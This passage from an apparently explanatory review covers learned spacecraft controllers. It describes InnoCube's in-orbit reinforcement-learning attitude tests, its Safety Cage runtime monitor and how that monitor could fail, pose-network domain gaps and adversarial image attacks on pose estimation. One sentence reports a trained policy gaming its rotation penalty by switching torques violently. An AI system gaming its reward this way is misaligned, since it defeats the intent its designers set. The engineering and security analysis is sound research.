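where J is the wheel's moment of inertia, its resistance to being spun up, and I is the satellite's. For InnoCube, I is about 750 times J on two axes but only 173 times J on the long axis, so the satellite rolls about its long axis much more readily than it turns about the others.

Once a second, the policy received 39 numbers, including the current and previous attitude errors, turning rates and wheel speeds, and produced three wheel torques. Djebko and colleagues trained it with a variant of PPO in a simulator that varied the conditions, which is called domain randomisation. The aim is for the real satellite to resemble one of the variants used in training. They varied each moment of inertia by up to 15 per cent, made small changes to the orbit, and set sensor noise 20 per cent above the level they had measured on a ground copy of the satellite in a cooled vacuum chamber.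 A second round of training added starting rotations of up to 5 degrees a second on each axis, and errors of up to 25 per cent in the correction for the satellite's own magnetism, which twists it in the Earth's magnetic field.

The reward was highest within about 1 degree of the target. In the second round, the team also penalised fast rotation. They then had to penalise abrupt changes of command, because the policy could otherwise reduce the rotation penalty by switching its torques violently back and forth.

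The first manoeuvre, on 30 October 2025, used the policy from before this second round. It settled in 114 seconds, where settling means that the error on every axis drops below 1 degree and stays there for at least 15 seconds. It held the attitude for the remaining 276 seconds of the recording, with a largest error of 0.66 degrees. The team had tightened the safety limits after launch, so the wheels delivered at most 15 per cent of the torque available in training. The policy tolerated this distribution shift without retraining.

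On 17 December, the retrained policy made seven turns in a single session. The last six were identical 120-degree rotations, so they are the best ones to compare with simulation. InnoCube's conventional controller had made the same turns two days earlier. The table gives the settling times in seconds.

| Turn | Policy in orbit | Policy in simulation | Conventional controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
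| 2 | 92 | 38 | Did not settle |
| 3 | 66 | 38 | 66 |
| 4 | 44 | 36 | Did not settle |
| 5 | 96 | 38 | 72 |
| 6 | 74 | 38 | 74 |
| 7 | 44 | 36 | Did not settle |

The simulator predicted nearly the same time for every turn, with an average of 37 seconds. In orbit, the turns averaged 69 seconds, and their times varied by more than a factor of two. Final accuracy transferred from simulation to orbit much better, with error staying below 1 degree on every axis once the policy had settled. The same was true in a separate session of six different turns, which took between 52 and 124 seconds.

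The conventional controller settled within 1 degree on three of its seven repeated turns and two of its six varied ones. All of its turns met the limit only when Djebko and colleagues relaxed it to 1.8 degrees for the first set and 2 degrees for the second. They caution against treating the results as a contest between the controller and the policy, because InnoCube's designers had hand-tuned the controller for a mission whose strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees. The conventional controller also gave smoother commands than the policy.

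Its published settings suggest why it stopped short. It is a proportional-derivative controller, a PID controller without the term for accumulated error. When the satellite is at rest with an error of θ, the torque it commands is

k·sin(θ/2)

On the long axis, k is about 0.0008 newton metres. The smallest torque a wheel can deliver is 0.000015 newton metres, according to the simulator's parameters, and the command falls below that minimum once the error is less than about 2 degrees. On the other two axes, where k is five times larger, the command doesn't fall below the minimum until the error is less than 0.4 degrees. This matches the flight data, where the long axis had by far the largest errors. If this is the explanation, an engineer could remove much of the policy's advantage by changing one constant or adding the missing term.

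Both sets of results are also limited because the satellite measured its attitude with gyroscopes alone. Like Schiaparelli's, its software added up the measured turning rates to get an angle, so a constant error of b degrees a second would grow into an angle error of b·t after t seconds. An error of 0.01 degrees a second would reach 2.8 degrees during the 276 seconds that it held its attitude in October. Djebko and colleagues used gyroscopes alone because InnoCube has no star tracker, and its magnetometer and sun sensors together didn't yet give an accurate continuous attitude. Before most turns they set the satellite's current attitude to a chosen value. The reported errors of less than 1 degree therefore describe how well the policy followed the satellite's own estimate. The true attitude could have drifted further, and there was no other measurement to check it against.

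### Faults that the simulator lacked

The reaction wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones. At the start of a session, each wheel could fail to respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds, so one wheel might begin turning while the other two stayed still. Near zero speed, a wheel sometimes stopped responding and then changed speed suddenly. The speed sensors also gave false readings, with sudden spikes of more than 150 revolutions a minute.

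Djebko and colleagues knew before launch that the wheels were unreliable below 350 revolutions a minute in either direction. They trained a second network to keep the wheels out of that range using magnetorquers, electric coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field. This took more than 33 minutes, but early tests had to fit into ground station passes of at most 12 minutes, so the team flew the wheel network alone. The long-axis wheel was later limited to 700 revolutions a minute, which put half its permitted range inside the unreliable band.

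On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond to the policy's commands for several seconds, then jumped to a new speed. The policy could not hold the target in the meantime, and settling took 132 seconds. On 13 December, the satellite was already rolling at about 6 degrees a second when the session began and the wheels failed to respond. At that rate it would roll 123 degrees in 20 seconds. The policy took 58 seconds to bring it to the target, including the wait for the last wheel. The dead time occurs only when the wheels switch on, so it can't explain the slow turns later in the 17 December session. The low-speed sticking is a more likely cause.

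A false wheel speed could cause more trouble, because wheel speed is one of the policy's inputs. On 15 December, the reading for the long-axis wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions a minute while the satellite's attitude stayed steady. A real jump of that size would have changed the roll rate by 6.4 degrees a second, so a simple comparison with the gyroscopes could have shown that the reading was false. The policy had no explicit check of this kind, but it also received the attitude and turning rates and may have relied mainly on them.

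The team chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the policy because they wanted to see how it handled conditions it had never met. It handled them well, but on a task that tolerates delay. A 20-second delay sets the satellite back 20 seconds, and feedback can correct the attitude once the wheels respond. In the earlier docking example, where the thrusters had to reverse within 19 seconds, the same delay would make the collision unavoidable, however good the policy was.

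### The Safety Cage and the option of doing nothing

InnoCube's software included the Safety Cage, a separate module that ran in parallel with the policy and compared the satellite's telemetry with fixed limits. It is an example of runtime assurance, which means checking a controller's commands and their effects during operation. The design follows a European handbook on machine learning in space systems. The team chose the limits after listing the ways a faulty controller could endanger the satellite. Their main worry was fast rotation, which could strain the flexible antennas, weaken communications and reduce power from the solar panels.

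| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Change in wheel speed | 100 revolutions a minute each second |
| Wheel speed, two broad axes | 1,500 revolutions a minute |
| Wheel speed, long axis | 700 revolutions a minute |
| Satellite rotation | 20 degrees a second on any axis |
| Length of an experiment | 15 minutes |

The software reduced excessive torque and speed commands to the limits. If the satellite itself rotated too fast, the Safety Cage switched off the policy and stopped all actuator commands. After a set time, it also turned off the wheels to save power, and an operator on the ground had to reset the system.

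The wheel speed limits also matter during shutdown. When a wheel stops, the satellite's rotation rate changes by the wheel's speed multiplied by J/I. Stopping a wheel at its limit would add about 12 degrees a second on either of the broad axes and 24 on the long one. The limits alone therefore don't guarantee that rotation about the long axis will stay below 20 degrees a second during a manoeuvre or after a shutdown, but they keep the possible excess small. The original training allowed wheel speeds more than ten times higher, which could have left the satellite spinning violently.

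InnoCube can idle safely in almost any attitude. It has solar panels on all four long sides, so it gathers more power than it uses even while tumbling. It is in no danger of hitting anything and can wait for an operator. In runtime assurance, the safe set is the set of states from which the fallback can still prevent harm. For InnoCube, this set covers nearly every state the satellite is likely to reach.

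A lander cannot safely respond to a fault by issuing no more commands. If the lander 180 metres above the ground, descending at 30 metres a second, were over the Moon, it would hit the surface 5.3 seconds after the commands stopped, at 39 metres a second. A craft on a docking approach would keep coasting towards its target at whatever speed it had when the commands stopped. Life support allows more time, since a large cabin can do without carbon dioxide removal for hours, though not indefinitely. A lander or a docking craft therefore needs a fallback that can fly the vehicle, which is much harder to build than one that only shuts the controller off.

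The Safety Cage did not intervene in the reported experiments. The policy stayed within the limits, so the flights provide no evidence that the shutdown would have worked in orbit. APIARY's switch to a conventional controller has been tested in orbit, but only once. The Safety Cage and the policy could also have failed together, because both received turning rates from the same gyroscopes. A gyroscope that read too low could have led the policy to spin the satellite faster without the Safety Cage detecting a problem. A false wheel-speed reading could cause an unnecessary shutdown, which would do no harm on InnoCube but could destroy a lander.

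### How much a few successes can prove

If a controller fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that run of successes would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

All seven turns in the session of 17 December succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 35 per cent on the failure rate. A controller that failed on about one turn in three would complete seven in a row in about one session in 20. For a large number n of successes with no failures, the bound is close to 3/n, so showing that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

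| Successes without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for 13 successes combines the two planned sessions of the retrained policy. At seven turns a session and one session a day, InnoCube would need about 14 months to reach 3,000 turns. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 turns.

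APIARY's record is weaker because it includes a failure. One failure in eight manoeuvres gives an upper bound of 47 per cent on the failure rate, and one failure in two docking attempts gives 97 per cent. The 100,000 simulated tasks estimate the policy's success rate to within a fraction of a percentage point, but only in the simulator. The flight can't confirm that figure, because a robot with a true failure rate of 8 per cent would fail exactly once in eight manoeuvres about 36 per cent of the time, and many other failure rates would fit the result just as well.

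These bounds are also too optimistic, because the trials were not independent. InnoCube made its seven turns within 13 minutes, with the same wheels at similar temperatures, and six of the turns were the same. A fault that appears only when the wheels are hot, or only after a year in orbit, would not have appeared in any of them. Even thousands of repetitions under those conditions would provide little evidence about other conditions. Trials that vary the starting attitude, temperature, wheel speed and age of the hardware provide much more, even though the formula gives them the same weight.

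Conventional controllers also often fly after few trials in space, but engineers can calculate how they will behave between the tested points, as with the torque threshold on InnoCube's long axis. The safety case for a trained policy has to depend more on test results. Both flight teams acknowledge the problem. Djebko and colleagues call for formal verification to complement the Safety Cage, and Chapin and colleagues describe verifiable safety guarantees as a critical need for future research.

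### Giving a network less authority

There are ways to fly a network without handing it the vehicle. An earlier European project, HOPAS, planned to add a policy's output to that of a conventional controller aboard OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite for testing software:

command = PID command + policy's correction

If designers cap the correction, the conventional controller can keep most of its authority, and the policy can improve or worsen the command only by a limited amount. According to Djebko and colleagues, however, the project tested full closed-loop control by the policy only in simulation and on the ground. On that basis, they claim that LeLaR was the first successful demonstration of AI-based attitude control in orbit.

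One flight test used a neural network only as an advisor, to diagnose problems without controlling the spacecraft. Advanced Space (2024) reports that it uploaded a trained model to CAPSTONE, a satellite that had completed its main mission in orbit around the Moon, to classify navigation anomalies.

The American asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to move its Solo system from advising engineers to fully controlling a spacecraft over two flights. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* (2026) describes Solo as an AI model that monitors about 2,500 sensors, looks for anomalies and decides what the spacecraft should do next. It works on top of conventional flight software. On the first flight, aboard a 200-kilogram spacecraft called DeepSpace-2, Solo is to run in shadow mode, receiving live data and proposing decisions that the spacecraft won't carry out, while engineers stay in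 charge. On the second, Autonomy-1, Solo is to have control. *'Without a single command from the ground'* (Wall, 2026) reports that the company aims to complete that whole mission, after separation from the rocket, with no commands from Earth.

Shadow mode is an easy way to find obvious mistakes. Engineers can compare each proposal with what they did and investigate the differences, and a long cruise should produce far more decisions than LeLaR's few turns. But the operators still fly the spacecraft. If Solo proposes a slightly wrong manoeuvre, their correct one keeps the craft on course, and Solo is never tested in the situation its error would have created. A shadow test therefore can't show how one poor command leads to a worse one. Serious faults may also be too rare on one flight to test the decisions that matter most.

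The first flight is running late. Aerospace America reported that AstroForge had finished assembling DeepSpace-2 by June 2026 and that the spacecraft would travel with IM-3, a lunar lander built by Intuitive Machines. AstroForge's page, *DEEPSPACE-2*, gives a launch date in the last quarter of 2026. But according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026), IM-3 had not flown by 14 November, and NASA's schedule listed it for early 2027.

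The delay reduces the value of the rehearsal. DeepSpace-2 needs three to nine months to reach its asteroid, and AstroForge intends to launch Autonomy-1 in 2027 as well. Unless Autonomy-1 is also delayed, Solo could take control of it before engineers have seen how Solo would have handled DeepSpace-2's arrival.

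## Laboratory tests of navigation under unfamiliar conditions

Flight conditions can differ from a spacecraft's simulator in two ways. The camera may return images unlike the training pictures because the lighting, surfaces or background differ, much as when Ingenuity flew over bare sand instead of pebbles. Or the vehicle may respond differently to the same command because its mass, thrust or surroundings have changed, as with InnoCube's sticking reaction wheels. Both are distribution shifts, but they need different tests and remedies. Changed dynamics affect the vehicle's motion, which its sensors can usually measure, but a misread image gives a wrong pose that the spacecraft may have no way to check.

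### Rendered pictures and laboratory photographs

Engineers train pose networks almost entirely on computer-rendered images, because they rarely have photographs of a satellite in orbit with its exact pose recorded. SPEED+, the main benchmark, measures how well this training carries over to photographs. According to *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022), SPEED+ contains 59,960 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and photographs of a model of Tango in a robotics laboratory. In the 6,740 "lightbox" photographs, panels imitate the diffuse light that Earth reflects, and in the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs, an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight.

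The most accurate networks find the pose indirectly, by locating known points on the satellite, such as its corners. If a point is at position Y on the satellite, it appears in the image at

y = π(R·Y + t)

where R is the satellite's rotation, t its position relative to the camera, and π the camera's projection. The network marks 11 such points on Tango, and a conventional solver then finds the R and t that fit them best.

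According to Dolgov (2026) in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, photographs are harder than renders because the SPEED+ renderer shades foil and metal with a fast approximate formula, which misses the bright reflections, hard shadows and saturated pixels of real images. The photographs cover the same distances as the renders, so a loss of accuracy comes from their appearance and not from harder views.

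Pose estimates were much less accurate on photographs than on renders in ESA's first pose competition, in 2019, which used an earlier set of Tango images and ranked teams on renders. Its score adds the rotation error in radians to the position error as a fraction of distance. The winner scored 0.0094 on renders and 0.3752 on photographs, 40 times worse, and the median increase in error among the top ten was 8.5-fold. *Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) reports that only three solutions did better on photographs, possibly because the photographs showed a limited range of poses.

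*How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap* (2024) explains that closing this gap was a goal of ESA and Stanford University's 2021 competition, which ranked teams on the SPEED+ photographs. The team TangoUnchained won in diffuse light. Another team, lava1302, won in direct light, but its average rotation error was more than twice as large in diffuse light, according to the results in *FastPose-ViT* (2025).

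Later networks, trained without any photographs, did better. They include EagerNet and SPNv3, which *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) describes. Church and Nikolian (2026), in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, report the lowest errors they know of. They started from DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, and trained small added components on the renders. The table gives average rotation errors in degrees.

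| Method | Trained on photographs? | Diffuse light | Direct light |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained, 2021 competition | Yes | 3.19 | 4.30 |
| lava1302, 2021 competition | Yes | 6.66 | 2.73 |
| EagerNet, 2023 | No | 1.75 | 2.66 |
| SPNv3, largest version, 2024 | No | 2.03 | 3.40 |
| FastPose-ViT, 2025 | No | 12.26 | 18.28 |
| Church and Nikolian, 2026 | No | 1.17 | 1.56 |

FastPose-ViT calculates the pose directly from the image. So does the network in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to separate lighting from structure. Church and Nikolian report that this network's average error was above 11 degrees in both kinds of light, so handling light explicitly hasn't yet outperformed locating points.

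The newest figures somewhat overstate how well the method would work in orbit. Church and Nikolian cropped each photograph using Tango's true position, which a spacecraft would have to estimate. The benchmark is also easier than orbit in one respect, because it lacks the overexposed images most likely to make a network fail. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) points out that the benchmark's creators removed severely overexposed photographs.

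### Rare failures behind a small average

If 999 images have a rotation error of 1 degree and one has an error of 180 degrees, the average error is only 1.18 degrees. If a docking port is 1 metre from the target's centre, an error of 1 degree misplaces it by less than 2 centimetres, but an error of 180 degrees can misplace it by 2 metres.

Church and Nikolian's best system was wrong by more than 30 degrees on 13 of the 9,531 photographs, about one in 730. These photographs were often nearly black or full of glare. In many cases, the system confused Tango with its mirror image, an easy mistake because the satellite is so symmetrical.

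That system combines three networks, each of which examines four rotated copies of the image. Based on Church and Nikolian's timings on a small NVIDIA computer, a full estimate would take about 1.5 seconds. The last 10 metres of Hinkel's docking plan take 133 seconds, enough for about 89 estimates. If failures came at random at the benchmark rate, 11 per cent of approaches would include at least one failure. Real failures would probably cluster, because glare that spoils one image is likely to spoil the next. Fewer approaches would then be affected, but each could lose its pose estimate for many seconds, which is much harder for a navigation filter to handle than one bad reading.

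### Preparing a network for real light

Domain randomisation, which InnoCube's team used to vary inertia and sensor noise, also works on images. Engineers randomly change the brightness, contrast, blur and glare of the training images.

Dolgov tested the effect of randomisation on a deliberately simple network. The simplicity makes the effect easy to isolate, but the network's errors are far too large for navigation. Without randomisation, its average rotation error was 18 degrees on renders, 67 degrees in diffuse light and 88 degrees in direct light. Random guessing would give about 126 degrees. With randomisation, the error in diffuse light fell to 57 degrees, and it fell in all three training runs. In direct light it fell to 84 degrees, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

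Dolgov's explanation is that gradual brightness changes and soft glare imitate diffuse light rather than the hard edges of direct sunlight. The evidence for it is mixed. The randomised pictures were statistically far from both sets of photographs, though closer to the lightbox set. When Dolgov kept the network's image-processing layers fixed and trained only the final ones, however, randomisation helped more in direct light. Still, engineers can't assume that more variation will help in all conditions.

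Better performance in the simulator is also not a reliable sign of progress. With the image-processing layers fixed, using seven times as many training pictures and richer image features cut the error on renders from 95 to 59 degrees, but in direct light the error fell only from 117 to 114 degrees.

Another remedy is to adapt the network to photographs without known poses. In self-training, the network estimates the poses, and engineers train it further on the estimates that seem reliable. Church and Nikolian cite a 2026 study by Bergia and colleagues in which self-training reduced the average error from 3.27 to 2.57 degrees in diffuse light and from 4.06 to 3.25 degrees in direct light. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes a competition entry that also adapted to the unlabelled photographs, using a separate network for each kind of light.

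A simpler method changes only the network's normalisation, the step that rescales internal signals by their average and spread. Dolgov recalculated those two statistics from half of the photographs and tested the network on the other half. The average error fell by about 5 degrees in diffuse light and 9 degrees in direct light.

All of these methods need photographs taken in the right conditions. A spacecraft could collect some from a safe distance, but the light may change as it approaches. In a 2023 survey, Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues listed the drop in accuracy from rendered to real images among the obstacles to using such networks on missions. The best average results have improved a great deal since then, but only for a laboratory model of one satellite.

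### Does confidence fall when error rises?

A pose network usually gives a confidence value with each pose estimate. A spacecraft could ignore low-confidence estimates if confidence reliably fell as the error grew.

Church and Nikolian's results partly support this idea. In diffuse light, a smaller version of their network had a median confidence of 0.90 on photographs it got right and 0.39 on those where its error exceeded 30 degrees. Discarding the least confident 2 per cent of photographs removed most of these large errors, but removing all of them, roughly 42, required discarding 10 per cent, or about 950 photographs. For the larger network, discarding 2 per cent removed all the large errors. Church and Nikolian found these thresholds after the test, using the true poses, and a different satellite or light might need a different threshold.

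A filter also needs to know how large the error might be, which is a stricter requirement than ranking good images above bad ones. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, tested this using conformal prediction, a way of turning a network's outputs into regions that should contain the truth with a chosen probability. For each image with a known pose, they calculated

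s = max(p × distance between the estimated and true point)

where p is the network's confidence in a point and the maximum is over all 11 points. They then chose a threshold τ that about 90 per cent of the renders stayed below. On a new image, they drew a circle of radius τ/p around each estimated point, so lower confidence gave a larger circle. The possible poses are those that place all 11 points inside their circles.

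If the new images come from the same distribution as the renders, the set of poses will include the true pose about 90 per cent of the time. The same would hold for photographs if confidence fell in proportion to the rise in error, because the product s would keep the same distribution. The results for photographs show that confidence did not fall in that proportion.

| Intended coverage | Light | True pose included | No possible pose | Wrong poses only |
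|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Diffuse | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Direct | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | Diffuse | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 80% | Direct | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |

When no pose fits all 11 circles, the software can at least reject the image. The cases in the last column are more dangerous, because the software has a plausible set of poses and no sign that the true one is missing.

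Chenni and colleagues reduced these silent failures by changing the images they used to set τ. They trained a second network to make renders look like photographs without moving the satellite, so the known poses still applied. With an intended coverage of 90 per cent, actual coverage rose to about 93 per cent in both kinds of light, and silent failures fell to about 3 per cent. However, the circles became much larger and the poses less accurate. Coverage on real images is also no longer guaranteed, since it depends on how closely the network's errors on the altered renders match its errors on photographs.

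Dolgov found a more severe failure. A range of orientations that contained the true one for 90 per cent of renders contained it for only 21 to 38 per cent of lightbox photographs and 9 to 15 per cent of sunlamp photographs. These figures are low partly because the network was simple and the range had a fixed width, even for difficult images. Recalculating the normalisation statistics made the pose estimates more accurate but raised these figures only to 24 to 40 per cent for lightbox photographs and 11 to 20 per cent for sunlamp photographs. Engineers therefore have to recheck a network's confidence after adapting it, even if its accuracy has improved.

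### Detecting an unfamiliar image

An out-of-distribution detector looks for signs other than the network's own confidence that an image may be unlike the training data. One common method compares several networks trained from different random starting points. If M networks give outputs yₘ with average ȳ, their disagreement is

(1/M) Σ ‖yₘ − ȳ‖²

Networks that agree on familiar images often disagree on unfamiliar ones, where their training did little to determine the answer. But networks trained on the same pictures can share a mistake. All three of Church and Nikolian's networks failed on one photograph in each lighting set. If all three had mistaken the satellite for the same mirror image, they would have disagreed only slightly.

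A second method measures how far an image is from the training data. Engineers record the network's internal features, a list of numbers f, for many training images, and calculate their average μ and covariance Σ. For a new image, the squared distance is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

This formula gives more weight to changes in features that hardly vary in training. But the network won't necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong. In Dolgov's comparison, the brightness distributions of renders and sunlamp photographs differed by 0.83 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. If a network's features differed as much, a detector tuned on renders would reject nearly every photograph, including the many that Church and Nikolian's network handled correctly. A detector tuned on photographs would be more useful, but it would need the same scarce images as the network.

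A navigation filter's gate offers a third check. If ν is the difference between the filter's predicted pose and the network's answer, and S its expected covariance, the gate rejects the answer when

νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

exceeds a chosen limit. A satellite can't turn upside down between two images, so this test should catch an isolated mirror-image error. A simple check of distance would not: Church and Nikolian found that it caught only one such error in each lighting set, because the others gave plausible distances.

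The network can help to set how much weight the navigation filter gives each point. *Evaluation of tightly- and loosely-coupled approaches in CNN-based pose estimation systems* (Pasqualetto Cassinis, Fonod and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that produces a map of likely locations for each point. A broad patch on the map indicates a less certain location, so the filter gives it less weight. This method was tested only on synthetic images of ESA's Envisat satellite. On photographs, a network could produce a narrow patch in the wrong place, and the filter would then give that location too much weight.

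The gate also needs a good starting estimate. If the first few poses are wrong in the same way, the filter may accept them and reject later correct ones, as HAKUTO-R's altitude filter did. The gate can also miss gradual errors. On sunlamp photographs, the distance estimates from Dolgov's network changed by only 0.11 to 0.33 metres for each metre the true distance changed. If a craft moved 5 metres closer, the network's estimate could change by less than 2 metres, with no sudden jump for the filter to reject. An independent measurement of speed or distance would reveal the mismatch.

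### Changed dynamics near an asteroid

A controller can also fail with perfect navigation if the vehicle or its surroundings differ from the model used to compute its commands. In *Distributionally Robust Adaptive Iterative Covariance Steering for Small-Body Proximity Operations*, Khatana, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for a spacecraft flying halfway around an asteroid with a radius of 185 metres. Neither of their controllers was a neural network, but a learned policy trained with an inaccurate gravity model would face the same problem.

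A planner first calculated a path and a feedback rule that would keep the spacecraft's likely positions outside a keep-out boundary, set 1 metre beyond the collision distance from the asteroid. The simulation then varied the gravity, the sunlight pressure and the size of random disturbances. Gravity could be anywhere from 1 to 199 per cent of the planned value, which is a stress test rather than a realistic range for a known asteroid.

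In half of the runs, Khatana and colleagues added an adaptive controller. If u is the commanded acceleration and h the unexpected part, then

actual acceleration = modelled acceleration + u + h

The adaptive controller compares predicted and measured motion to estimate h, then adds a command that approximately cancels h. A low-pass filter smooths this correction so that the thrusters don't respond to every brief fluctuation.

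| Result in 1,000 paired trials | Planner alone | With adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the keep-out boundary | 327 | 2 |
| Hit the asteroid | 164 | 0 |

The median clearance was similar in the two cases, so it did not reflect most of the benefit. Khatana and colleagues also calculated the average clearance in the worst 1 per cent of trials, called conditional value at risk. With the planner alone, this average was negative for most of the manoeuvre, meaning that the spacecraft in those trials were on average inside the boundary. It never became negative with the adaptive controller, even though two violations remained, because the other trials in the worst 1 per cent had enough clearance to offset them.

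With no collisions in 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate is 0.3 per cent for this simulator and this range of disturbances. The simulation also gave the spacecraft its exact position and velocity, and its thrusters were strong enough to cancel every disturbance.

The paper's mathematical safety condition adds little support for this result. It requires a margin of at least ρ/√ε beyond the boundary, where ρ is the limit on the mismatch between the planned and true distributions of the spacecraft's state, and ε is the accepted risk. The published values, ρ = 0.128 asteroid radii and ε = 0.01, give a margin of 237 metres. The planned path starts and ends only 14 metres outside the boundary, so it doesn't meet the condition, and the evidence for safety comes from the trials.

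### Updating a network in flight

Domain randomisation is meant to prepare a network for a change before launch, while an online update changes the network's weights during the mission. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, simulated a spacecraft with four reaction wheels, two of which lost 50 and 75 per cent of their effectiveness, respectively, for part of the run. A conventional controller issued the main command, and a six-layer network added a correction.

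Changing a whole network can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which it gets better at a new task but loses its ability to do an old one. Taheri and colleagues therefore updated a single layer. Before the run, they made small random changes to each layer and measured the effect on pointing error, which led them to choose the fourth. Its weights W then changed according to

dW/dt = Γ·δ·zᵀ − γ·W

where δ is the pointing error traced back to that layer, z is the layer's input, and Γ and γ set the rates of change. The first term adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the second prevents them from growing without limit. Updating the fourth layer gave a smaller error than updating the first or fifth, or making no update. Taheri and colleagues also proved that the error stays within a bound, assuming that the normal dynamics are known and the wheels can counter the disturbance.

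When the pointing error is close to zero, the equation reduces to dW/dt = −γW, so the second term shrinks the weights towards zero instead of returning them to their trained values. A long period with little pointing error could therefore erase some of what the layer learned before launch. Replacing W in the second term with its difference from the trained weights would avoid this.

Information about a fault doesn't always help an update. Taheri and colleagues also gave the conventional controller an estimate of how much effectiveness each wheel had lost. An estimate of 40 per cent improved pointing for the wheel that had lost 50 per cent. An estimate of 45 per cent worsened it for the wheel that had lost 75 per cent, even though that estimate was closer to the truth than assuming a healthy wheel.

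This kind of update can compensate for a weak wheel because the sensors measure the result of each command. It can't correct a false measurement. If a sensor has a constant bias b, then

measured error = true error + b

and an update that reduces the measured error to zero leaves a true error of −b. The better it works, the more closely the spacecraft follows the wrong estimate.

Learning from images in flight has a similar weakness. In self-training, if the network confidently mistakes a pose for its mirror image, the error becomes a training example, and further training could make the network repeat it. In the laboratory, researchers can detect such errors by comparing the network's estimates with known poses. A spacecraft would need another source of pose information, such as lidar, to provide correct examples or at least to reject bad ones.

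An update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. If a controller completes 3,000 trials without a failure and its weights then change, those trials were of the previous version. Engineers could collect flight data, retrain the network on the ground and repeat the old tests before uploading it. That would suit slow changes, such as an ageing wheel or a gradual loss of thrust. If a sudden fault occurs close to another vehicle, there is no time to retest an update before it takes effect. Engineers could limit how far the weights may move and test the network across that range before launch, but this would rule out repairs that need a larger change.

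## Experiments with deliberate interference

The unfamiliar images in the laboratory tests came from ordinary light and imperfect rendering. An attacker could instead choose the input that makes a network fail worst, even if it would almost never occur by accident. The attacker would need access to the training data, the onboard software, the communication link, or the scene and signals that the sensors receive.

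| Route | What an attacker would change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures or sensor records that a model learns from | Laboratory attacks on pose and telemetry networks |
| Onboard software | The model's stored weights or the programs around it | Conjecture for learned controllers |
| Communication link | Commands, updates or images in transit | Intrusions into real ground systems; altered images only in simulation and the laboratory |
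| Scene | Markings or light on the target vehicle | One laboratory test with a projector |
| Sensor signals | Radio or laser signals that a sensor measures | Conjecture, by analogy with accidental sensor faults |

Intruders have reached the ground systems of real missions. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024) cites a JPL list of seven attacks on space systems between 2007 and 2016, including an intrusion in November 2011 that affected missions. ESA doesn't link any of them to a neural network, and the attacks on neural networks described below all took place on the ground.

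Distance protects an orbiting spacecraft from most physical tampering, such as painting a pattern on its surface, though someone could do that before launch. The ground side is more exposed because data, software and equipment come from many suppliers. SPARTA's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), part of the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of possible attacks on spacecraft, lists science archives, simulated scenes and routine sensor records as places where someone could corrupt training data. The mission's engineers would then upload the resulting model as a routine update.

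An attacker who can alter images inside a spacecraft's computer may also be able to alter its thruster commands, and would then not need to mislead a neural network. Altering images makes sense mainly if the camera's data path is less protected than the command path, or if the attacker wants the result to look like an ordinary navigation fault.

### Why a small change can have a large effect

Suppose someone changes each of an image's n colour values by a small amount δᵢ. The network's distance estimate then changes by approximately

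g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the estimate's sensitivity to value i. Random noise makes some terms positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel. If every change has the right sign, all the terms add up. For changes of equal size, the directed total can be up to √n times the typical random one.

An image of 744 by 480 pixels with three colours has 1,071,360 values, so a change designed to increase the error can have about 1,000 times the effect of equally faint random noise. If each value changes by 1 per cent of its full range, the errors can add up to about 10 metres even if a full-range change in one value would shift the output by only 0.9 millimetres on average. This estimate treats the network as linear, which fails for larger changes, and a stronger attack doesn't always do more harm.

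### A simulated rendezvous under attack

An ESA-funded project at City, University of London used images of that size. In *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025) trained a network on rendered views of the Jason-1 satellite at distances from 60 to 10 metres. On unaltered test images, its average error was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in orientation.

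They then altered the images with a standard one-step method, at strengths from 0.01 to 1 on a scale where 0 means no change. The method requires the network's weights and the correct pose for each image, which a real attacker might not have. Pose errors grew with strength. Orientation error stayed fairly steady up to 0.1 but rose sharply above 0.3.

To test whether these errors mattered, Wang and colleagues connected the network to a simple guidance rule that moved the camera from 60 metres to 10 metres from the target, with a tolerance of 1 metre. Each attack began at one of six distances and lasted 5 to 20 images. The table shows at how many of the six distances starting an attack made the camera miss its destination.

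| Attack strength | 5 images | 10 images | 15 images | 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
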